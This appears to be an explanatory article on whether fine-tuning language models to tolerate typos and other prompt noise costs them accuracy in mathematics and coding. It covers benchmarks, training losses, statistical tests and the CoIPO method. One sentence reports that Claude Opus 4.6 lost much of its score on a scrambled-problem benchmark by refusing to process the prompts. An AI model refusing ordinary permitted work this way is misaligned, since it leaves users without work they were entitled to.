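# Does training language models to tolerate noisy prompts weaken their mathematical reasoning and coding?

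## Prompt noise, the training meant to counter it, and the worry about its cost

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a request, called a prompt. People make mistakes when they type prompts, and models often answer worse as a result. Developers can train a model further to make it less sensitive to such mistakes, but that training changes the whole model and may unintentionally alter other abilities. Mathematics and programming are good places to look for these changes because a computer can mark the answers.

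The following problem is slightly reworded from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) illustrates with the same example. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May; how many does she sell over the two months? She sells 24 in May, so the answer is 72. A hurried user might type: "Natalia slels clips to 48 freinds in April and half as mnay in May; how mnay does she sell over the two motnhs?" The typos barely slow a human reader down, and a model should answer 72 to both versions.

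### Kinds of prompt noise

Prompt noise means changes to a prompt that should not affect the right answer: typos, rewordings, irrelevant sentences, and dropped, swapped or replaced words. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts noise by the size of the unit it changes. Character-level noise adds, deletes, repeats, replaces or swaps letters, as in "freinds". Word-level noise replaces a word with one of similar meaning. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "sequent" for "consecutive", a mistake a non-native speaker might make. Sentence-level noise adds sentences or rewords existing ones. In Natalia's problem, it could be a remark that her brother collects stamps. *PromptRobust* used cruder additions, such as "and true is true" repeated five times.

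All of this assumes that the noise doesn't change the prompt's meaning. If the typist leaves out 48, Natalia's problem has no answer, and a good response points out the missing number. If the typist swaps the digits, the prompt reads 84 and the correct total is 126, but a marking program with 72 as its answer key will mark 126 wrong. Training a model to answer 72 would be worse, because it would teach the model to ignore what is written in the prompt.

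A reported "typo effect" depends heavily on whether the typos could affect the numbers in a problem. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped adjacent characters in a tenth of the words of GSM8K problems. Among problems that four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had solved in the clean version, 77% of the right answers turned wrong when a swap hit a number, against 33% when it did not. They also found that scrambling the part of a problem that the solution needs lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points, while scrambling an irrelevant passage of equal length lowered it by 2.5.

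### How much noise still matters

Typos can make a model solve a maths problem incorrectly even when the numbers are intact. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model received "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has", and then reversed the relation between this year's quantity and last year's. Four typos, selected by searching for the most harmful edits, cut the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 43.7% to 27.1% on GSM8K, while four random ones left it at 39.2%. Adversarial and accidental typos are thus very different tests, and the figures below concern accidental ones.

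Typos lower accuracy partly because models split text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Extra words do much less damage. In experiments by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, the model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems, 84.0% on problems with fillers such as "um" and 70.6% on problems with typos from wrong keys.

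Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open-weight models in 12 languages. To imitate typos made on each language's keyboard, their program selects words, with a preference for longer ones, and replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps a character. It does not change numbers. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, translation and school mathematics. With about one typo for every ten words, the average score of the smallest of Google's Gemma models fell by 9.9%, and that of the largest fell by 3.7%.

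Those percentages are relative degradation, which is the drop in accuracy from clean to noisy prompts divided by the clean accuracy. Both models lost a little over two points. With typos, the small model scored 21.5 and the large one 59.1, which puts their clean scores near 23.8 and 61.4. The small model's relative degradation is much larger because its clean score was lower. In Alibaba's Qwen family, relative degradation did not shrink steadily with size, and was 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from the smallest model to the largest.

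The averages also hide differences between languages. Gemma's score on English prompts rose slightly with typos, from 56.4 to 57.5, while its Russian score fell by 11.9%. Mathematics scores fell more than classification scores, and the kind of typo mattered. With seven typos for every ten words, a mid-sized Gemma model solved 38.8% of school mathematics problems when the typos followed the keyboard layout and 12.0% when they ignored it. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training text already contained realistic typos.

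Noisy prompts can also hurt stronger models. Yang and colleagues added noise to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and measured the share that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Replaced words | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 94.5 |
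| Qwen3-235B | 95.7 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 |

With typos in the prompts, GPT-5 solved sixteen fewer problems and Claude Opus 4.5 five fewer. The typos altered about 35% of the words in a prompt, and fewer typos do less harm. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) simulated hitting neighbouring keys but left numbers unchanged. Five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters lost an average of 4.2 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on HumanEval. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell.

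It is unclear whether long reasoning before the answer helps models cope with typos. In the same work, Qwen3-8B lost 6.8 points to neighbouring-key typos with its reasoning mode off and 1.8 with it on. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, its score fell from 97% on clean GSM8K problems to 93% with wrong keys and 82% with swapped letters; with reasoning, it fell from 96% to 87% and 73%. One likely cause is that their typos could change numbers, and reasoning cannot recover the original number if 48 has become 84. That cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning also made GPT-5.4's losses larger on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday text. Both comparisons rest on samples of 100 to 164 problems, so small differences may be chance.

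The effect of noise varies between models and tests, so a single figure for it could mislead. In *LANTERN* (2026), the model Phi-4 lost 9.79% on a test of reasoning in ordinary language, while some smaller models improved slightly. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, went far beyond typos. They scrambled competition problems, for example by reversing the word order, and told the models how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and the open-weight model Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the prompts rather than because it reasoned badly.

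### Ways of training a model further

Robustness fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model's answers depend less on prompt noise. Ordinary instruction training does not seem to achieve this by itself. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised scores on clean prompts, but the instruction-trained Gemma models' scores on school mathematics still fell from about 48 to 33 when prompts had four typos for every ten words.

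The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the given answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each successive token. To train for robustness, a developer can take the misspelt version of Natalia's problem as $x$ and the worked solution ending in 72 as $y$.

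Supervised fine-tuning only ever shows the model what to imitate. Preference optimisation also shows it what to avoid, by raising the probability of a preferred item relative to a rejected one. Older versions first train a separate reward model to score answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without one. It uses the change that training has made to the log-probability of an answer $y$,

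$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and its loss compares this change for two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

$D$ is the training data, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model before training began. $\Delta(y)$ is therefore positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if it has made the answer less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes in probability; in the theory behind DPO, a larger $\beta$ means a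 larger penalty for differing from the reference model.

The loss depends only on the difference between $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$. With $\beta$ = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss for that pair drops from 0.693 to 0.626. It drops to the same value if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to produce the preferred answer, which matters when that answer is a correct proof or program.

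Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't need example solutions for the model to imitate. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt against the known result or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In a common version called GRPO, the weight of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for the group of attempts at that problem, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

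### The shared tests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems like Natalia's. Contract workers wrote the problems, each of which takes two to eight calculations to solve. Roughly 7,500 are for training and the rest for testing. Each answer is a number, which a test program has to find in the model's output. This step is called answer extraction, and with a poor extraction rule the program can mark a correct solution wrong.

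MATH is harder than GSM8K. In experiments by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% of a clean GSM8K sample and 68% of a sample of MATH algebra. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled MATH in 2021 from American school competitions. It has 12,500 problems, 5,000 of them for testing, in subjects from algebra to number theory and at five levels of difficulty. Its answers include fractions and algebraic expressions as well as whole numbers.

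The usual test for code is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each of its 164 problems gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. The result counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which are short checks that run the function on chosen inputs. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) works the same way with 974 easier tasks, most of them described in a single sentence. Experimenters commonly test on 500 of these tasks.

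Scores on both sets are normally pass@1, the share of problems whose first generated solution passes all the unit tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ solutions passes. If a model writes $n$ solutions to a problem and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which for $k = 1$ is simply $c/n$. As *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) cautions, the measure is only as good as the unit tests, and a wrong program can slip past weak ones.

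### Two questions about cost

Whether robustness fine-tuning lowers accuracy on clean prompts for the tasks it trains is a separate question from whether it lowers ability in mathematics and code that it never trained on. For example, a model fine-tuned on misspelt school mathematics problems might keep its clean GSM8K score but write worse programs, which no test on GSM8K would reveal.

Training a model to tolerate noisy prompts could plausibly weaken its mathematical reasoning and coding, because the training changes parameters that other abilities also rely on. A model that learns to ignore small differences in wording may also ignore one that matters, such as "at most" in place of "at least". But the training could plausibly improve these skills too, since noisy problems are still practice in solving problems, and a model that relies less on exact wording may follow the content better.

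At least one experiment found the feared loss of accuracy on clean questions. Hu and colleagues collected the correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to clean questions, then trained the same model to give those answers when the questions read like transcripts of speech. They trained only a small set of added parameters. In the stronger setting, accuracy on casual speech rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 58.0%. Relative degradation, the percentage drop in accuracy from clean questions to casual speech, went from 6% to slightly below zero, so by that measure the problem was solved even though the model got worse at clean questions. A gentler setting kept clean accuracy at 60.3% but did not improve accuracy on casual speech. Hu and colleagues report no control model given the same fine-tuning without the noise, so the loss may come from the fine-tuning and not from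 the noise.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, report higher scores on clean prompts. Their reinforcement learning method, built for noisy programming prompts, raised a small code model's score from 64.0% to 67.1% on clean HumanEval and from 47.4% to 51.2% on clean MBPP. They attribute the gains to a general benefit of training on test prompts, which earlier work had found without added noise.

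## How a loss of ability is tested

Without a control, Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the noise or the fine-tuning itself lowered their model's score on clean questions by 2.9 points. Such losses are often only a few points, so whether an experimenter detects them can depend on the number of test problems and how answers are marked.

### Three models, each tested twice

A full experiment compares three versions of one model. The untouched model gets no further training, the clean-trained control is fine-tuned on ordinary prompts, and the noise-trained model is fine-tuned the same way on the same data, but with noise added to the prompts. Testing each version on clean and noisy prompts gives six scores, as in this invented example.

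| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 60 | 50 |
| Clean-trained control | 66 | 55 |
| Noise-trained | 63 | 60 |

The untouched model scores 60 on clean prompts and 50 on noisy ones, so noise lowers its score by 10 points before any fine-tuning. The control scores 66 on clean prompts, and its 6-point gain over the untouched model comes from fine-tuning alone. The noise-trained model scores 63 on clean prompts, so adding noise to the training lowered clean accuracy by 3 points relative to the control, but it raised accuracy on noisy prompts by 5 points. Without the control, an experimenter would see clean accuracy rise from 60 to 63 and conclude that the noise did no harm.

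It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame the noise for a loss it did not cause. If the fine-tuning data are poor, the control and the noise-trained model might both fall to 55, and a researcher who compared the noise-trained model only with the untouched model would wrongly attribute the loss to the noise. A developer deciding whether to replace the untouched model still needs that comparison, because users will notice a loss whatever its cause.

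Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, used this design on a large scale. They fine-tuned each of six small code models on one clean and 32 noisy versions of a set of programming instructions, producing 198 fine-tuned models. They included the clean-trained models to isolate the effect of the noise. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Liu and colleagues tried five random seeds, found only minor variation and reported results for one. Even minor variation matters here, because the typical fall in pass@1 they report is about 1% to 3% relative to the clean-trained models.

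Some training methods have no obvious control. CoIPO, a preference method from *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026), trains a model to treat a clean prompt and its noisy version alike. That part of the training does nothing if the two prompts are identical. The nearest control is probably supervised fine-tuning on the same clean prompts and answers, but this changes the training method as well as removing the noise.

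The same design works for abilities that the training never exercised: the three models simply take a test from another field.

### How relative degradation can mislead

Many experimenters combine the clean and noisy scores into one number, relative degradation, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues use it as their measure of robustness, and Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) use it in *GSM-PLUS* under the name "performance drop rate".

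A model that scores 60% on clean prompts and 48% on noisy ones has a relative degradation of 12/60, or 20%. If training lowers its clean score to 50% and leaves its noisy score at 48%, its relative degradation falls to 2/50, or 4%. By this measure the model is five times as robust, although it answers noisy prompts no better and clean prompts much worse.

Something close to this happened in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Relative degradation fell from 6% to slightly below zero, but most of this apparent gain in robustness came from the model getting worse at clean questions. If clean accuracy had held steady while noisy accuracy improved as it did, relative degradation would have fallen only to 4.3%. The loss of clean accuracy alone would have lowered it to 1.4%.

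A real improvement can also look like a larger or smaller loss, depending on the measure. Li and colleagues tested models on GSM8K and on altered versions of its problems, some of which have new answers. The small model Mistral-7B scored 39.6% on the originals and 26.2% on the altered versions. A version fine-tuned on mathematics scored 77.8% and 56.3%. The drop grew from 13 to 22 percentage points, but shrank from 34% to 28% as a share of accuracy on the originals. Readers need both accuracies to see that the fine-tuned model scored higher on both sets of problems.

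### The smallest loss a test can show

A test set is a sample of the problems someone could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent problems, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the standard error of the difference between models A and B is

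$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

A difference counts as significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. Two equally able models would differ by more than that about one time in twenty.

If two models each solve about half of 161 HumanEval problems, the number Liu and colleagues used, each accuracy has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points and the difference between them has a standard error of 5.6 points. The smallest statistically significant loss is then 10.9 points. The same calculation gives these thresholds, in percentage points, for other tests and accuracies.

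| Test | Problems | Accuracy near 50% | Near 70% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 161 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| MBPP | 500 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

If a noise-trained model scores 3 points below its control on HumanEval, and both score near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 8. A finding of "no significant loss" on this test therefore doesn't rule out a serious loss. Quadrupling the number of problems only halves the smallest difference the test can detect.

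The thresholds in the table are also smaller than the losses a test can reliably detect. A model whose true loss equals the threshold will show a significant loss only about half the time, because chance pushes the measured difference above or below the true one. To detect a loss four times in five, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) replaces 1.96 with 2.80. The loss would then have to be nearly 16 points on 161 HumanEval problems, and about 5 points on GSM8K with accuracy near 70%.

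Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by pooling the comparisons. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired models tend to go in one direction. Thirty small losses can together be good evidence even when none is convincing alone. But the models all answered the same problems, so a quirk of those problems could push many of the comparisons the same way.

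Experimenters can also detect smaller differences between models without adding problems. A model that generates text with some randomness may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of problems. Averaging over several attempts reduces the variation between attempts, and comparing two models problem by problem reduces the variation due to the choice of problems, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, either technique alone lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to about 8, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

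Making a model's output deterministic is not a substitute for averaging over repeated answers. Miller gives a true-or-false example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If the model always gives its more likely answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions then triples, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

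### Counting lost and gained problems

Suppose a clean-trained control solves 300 of 500 problems and a noise-trained model solves 286. The difference is 14 problems, or 2.8 points, well below the roughly 6 points needed for statistical significance when comparing the two scores as independent samples. Comparing the models problem by problem shows that the noise-trained model failed 60 problems that the control solved and solved 46 that the control failed.

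McNemar's test uses only these 106 problems, since the ones on which the models agree carry no information about which is better. If the models were equally able, each of the 106 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{60 - 46}{\sqrt{60 + 46}} \approx 1.36,$$

which is short of the 1.96 required. The 95% interval for the loss is 2.8 points plus or minus 4.0, against plus or minus 6.1 without the pairing. That is a clear improvement in precision, but the result is still inconclusive.

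With 17 problems lost and 3 gained, the net loss would again be 14, but a split that uneven would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The same two accuracies can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a loss, depending on how often the models disagree. Readers who are given only the two averages can't tell how strong the evidence is. The formula is an approximation, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, switches to an exact calculation when the models disagree on fewer than 25 problems.

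The counts also matter because a small net change can hide large losses. In the first example, the noise-trained model failed a fifth of the problems that the control could solve, although the net loss was only 2.8 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts losses and gains separately because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing models to save memory often changed their accuracy by 2 points or less while 5% or more of the answers changed.

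In Li and colleagues' GSM8K results, Mistral-7B solved both the original and the altered version of a problem in 18.7% of pairs. It solved only the original in 20.9% of pairs and only the altered version in 7.5%, a net drop of 13.4 percentage points.

However, a model may fail a problem it previously solved without having lost any ability. If it has a one-half chance of solving each problem, then across two runs it will solve about a quarter of the problems only the first time and another quarter only the second time. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of lucky guesses, which works for multiple-choice questions but not for mathematics or code with open answers. For those, the experimenter can run the control twice and count the problems it solves the first time but fails the second. Only losses beyond that number need an explanation other than chance.

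### Finding the answer in the output

All of this assumes that the test program marks answers correctly. GSM8K's reference solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and a strict extraction rule accepts only a number that follows those signs. A lenient rule might take the last number in the output. If a model solves Natalia's problem and ends with "She sells 72 clips", only the lenient rule marks it correct. If it ends with "She sells 72 clips over 2 months", the lenient rule takes 2 as the answer, so both rules mark it wrong.

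The choice of rule for extracting answers can matter more than the choice of model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same GSM8K outputs from Qwen3-8B with three such rules. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it required the hash signs that GSM8K puts before the final answer, and 54.6% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs.

A constant marking error would do little harm if it affected all models equally, but training changes how a model writes its answers. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026), in *vSkipper*, measured this by comparing an existing version of Llama-3-8B, trained to skip some of its layers to save computation, with its base model on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The training had nothing to do with prompt noise, but the marking problem is the same.

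| Extraction rule | Change in accuracy after training (points) |
|---|---|
| Lenient: last number in the output | −5.53 |
| Strict: number after the hash signs | +5.31 |
| Combined: strict where it finds a number, otherwise lenient | −3.26 |

The strict rule could not extract an answer from a fifth of the base model's outputs, in some cases only because a dollar sign stood before the number. Training halved that share, so under the strict rule alone the model would have appeared to gain 5 points. The lenient rule failed on the trained model, because that model sometimes wrote a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer and the rule took 95 as the answer. This happened in 2.9% of the trained model's outputs and none of the base model's. The combined rule avoids both errors and shows a moderate loss.

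Reinforcement learning can also make a difference in answer format look like a difference in ability. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with different combinations of rewards. On GSM8K, one model scored 58.5% and another 66.0% under a strict rule that required the proper tags, but they scored 67.7% and 67.3% under a lenient rule. The first model had given the right number without the proper tags on about 9% of the problems. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) examined the MATH problems for which the original model had not put its answer in a box, as the marking program expects. Under strict marking, these problems contributed 2.75 points to the gain from training. They contributed 1.49 points when clear unboxed answers were also accepted, so nearly half of the 2.75 points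 came from a change of format.

A clean-trained control offers some protection against scoring errors caused by format, because it trains on the same answers as the noise-trained model and learns much the same format. The untouched model hasn't trained on those answers, which is another reason not to rely on it alone. Code tests don't require finding a number in the output, but they still need a rule for where the program ends. Liu and colleagues, for example, extended the list of character sequences at which their test program cuts off the model's output. A model that learns to add explanations around its code can lose points under a rule that worked before.

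### Misspellings copied into code

Noise in a coding prompt can also break the answer directly. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added noise to eight common tests, including HumanEval and GSM8K. The word-level noise includes typos, missing common words, stray spaces, and split or merged words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and added context includes a persona or an emotional appeal. The scores are percentages.

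| Model and test | Clean | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, HumanEval | 37.2 | 0.9 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HumanEval | 47.6 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 65.1 | 50.2 | 20.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | 53.8 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 65.6 |

When prompts contained word-level noise, almost none of the programs worked, yet Llama-3.3-70B lost only 3 points on GSM8K. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the noise into their code. One wrote "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The calculation is right, and a person reading the program would say that the model had understood the task, but Python cannot run it because of the spaces inside the words.

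These scores are therefore a poor measure of how noise affects reasoning about code. Splitting a variable's name is arguably not prompt noise, since Python treats the pieces as different names, which may change the right answer. Liu and colleagues added noise only to the natural-language parts of the prompt. When Yang and colleagues added typos to HumanEval prompts, GPT-5's score fell by ten points rather than to zero. A model trained on noisy prompts could gain 40 points on Brittlebench's version of HumanEval just by learning to repair spelling before writing code, with no change in its ability to program. Counting programs that fail to run separately from those that run but return a wrong value would help to distinguish better spelling repair from a change in programming ability.

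The clean scores are suspiciously low too. Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' sample of clean GSM8K problems but only 54% in this study, and adding irrelevant context raised its score by 12 points. A persona seems unlikely to have improved its arithmetic that much. More likely, the prompt or the rule for extracting answers did not suit the model, and the extra text changed how it wrote its answers.

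Brittlebench's multiple-choice results are less exposed to these problems, because the models had to put a letter between tags. The most harmful type of word-level noise lowered average scores on six such tests by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Under three damaging kinds of noise, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. Adding a single type of noise changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the variation they attribute to noise is ordinary variation between runs of a model.

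### What the tests can still show in strong models

Most robustness fine-tuning experiments use small models, which score well below the maximum on these tests. The small code model that Yang and colleagues trained started at 64% on HumanEval. The strongest models score close to the maximum. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists GSM8K and HumanEval among the tests on which the best models have passed 90%, and Claude Opus 4.5, already an older model, fails only three of HumanEval's 164 problems. Developers have begun to drop such tests from their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without a score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, though a developer may omit a score for reasons other than the test being too easy.

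Tests on which a strong model already scores high can still reveal serious damage. They leave little room to measure a gain, but there is plenty of room for the score to fall, and a high starting score makes a loss easier to detect statistically. If a model that solves nearly every problem loses six and gains none, the drop is already statistically significant. Six problems are 3.7 points on HumanEval, 1.2 on a 500-problem MBPP test and 0.5 on GSM8K.

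Easy benchmarks such as GSM8K are much less likely to expose moderate damage than severe damage, because their problems are well within the model's ability. Suppose a model gets one calculation in a thousand wrong, never corrects itself, and training doubles that error rate. On a GSM8K problem with four calculations, its accuracy falls from 99.6% to 99.2%, a difference of about five problems across the whole test, which chance could easily produce. On a task with 300 calculations, its accuracy falls from 74% to 55%.

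## Contrastive preference training on noisy prompts: the CoIPO experiment

*Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced CoIPO, a preference method that trains a model to treat clean and noisy prompts alike. The team, from the Chinese company Meituan and three universities, trained models on short questions about language, then tested them on GSM8K (mathematics) and MBPP (coding). The experiment therefore provides direct evidence on whether such training harms mathematics and coding when it includes neither.

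The CoIPO team concluded that training models to tolerate noisy prompts does not weaken their mathematical reasoning or coding. The models' scores show no statistically significant loss and some large gains on GSM8K. However, the tests could have missed a serious loss in the smaller models, and the gains are hard to interpret without a control model trained on clean prompts.

### Comparing prompts instead of answers

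CoIPO holds the correct answer fixed and compares prompts, whereas DPO compares two answers to one prompt. Each training example contains a clean prompt $x$, its correct answer $y$, a noisy version $x'$ of that prompt, and a clean prompt $u$ from an unrelated task. In one example, the task in the clean prompt is to decide whether two questions about growing long hair mean the same thing, and the correct answer is "no". The noisy version has "and 1+1=2" in the middle of the second question.

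The model reads each of the three prompts followed by the correct answer. At every position in the answer, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training pulls the probabilities under the noisy prompt and the clean prompt together, and pushes those under the noisy prompt and the unrelated prompt apart. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

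where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when $q$ gives very little probability to a token that is likely under $p$. If $p_t^{x}$ is the model's distribution at position $t$ of the answer after prompt $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoIPO}} = \sum_t \left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{x'} \,\|\, p_t^{x}\right) - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{x'} \,\|\, p_t^{u}\right)\right].$$

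Unlike the DPO loss, it has no frozen reference model to discourage large changes.

Suppose the vocabulary contained only "yes" and "no", and the model gave "no" a probability of 0.9 after the clean hair prompt, 0.6 after the noisy one and 0.5 after an unrelated one. The two distances are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{x'} \,\|\, p^{x}) = 0.6 \ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.311,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{x'} \,\|\, p^{u}) = 0.6 \ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020,$$

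so the loss is 0.291. Training can lower it in several ways, and only some of them are desirable. The table shows the probability of "no" after each prompt.

| Change to the model | Clean | Noisy | Unrelated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.291 |
| Noisy answer improves | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.258 |
| Clean answer gets worse | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.020 |
| Both answers become wrong | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.258 |
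| Only the unrelated answer changes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −1.783 |

The second row shows the intended outcome. In the third row, the model treats the clean and noisy prompts alike because it has become less sure of the correct answer to the clean one, which is the kind of harm robustness fine-tuning might cause. The fourth row has the same loss as the second, although the model now answers both versions wrongly. In the last row, the model has learned nothing about noise, but the loss is the lowest in the table. If "no" is also the correct answer to the unrelated prompt, the model is now almost certain to get that prompt wrong.

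### Whether anything keeps the correct answer likely

The formula cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth because it compares whole distributions, regardless of which token is correct. The correct answer only determines the positions where the distributions are compared and, in longer answers, the words that come before each position.

The team justifies the loss with information theory, aiming to maximise how much more information the clean prompt gives about the correct answer than the unrelated prompt does. The true probabilities of the answers are unknown, so they substitute the model's own predictions under the noisy prompt. The quantity to maximise then equals the CoIPO loss with its sign reversed. But it no longer depends on the correct answer, so if the model's prediction under the noisy prompt is wrong, the loss rewards agreement with that wrong prediction.

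An earlier method, COIN, has a safeguard against this. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, trained a model on pairs of differently worded instructions with the same input and answer. Their method works on the model's internal representation of a prompt and its answer, which is a long list of numbers, taken at the last token. For an original example with representation $h$, a reworded version $h^+$ and several contrasting examples $h_j^-$, the contrastive loss is

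$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar examples. The contrasting examples use the same instruction with a different input and answer, because Yan and colleagues had found that examples from different tasks were so easy to tell apart that they taught the model little.

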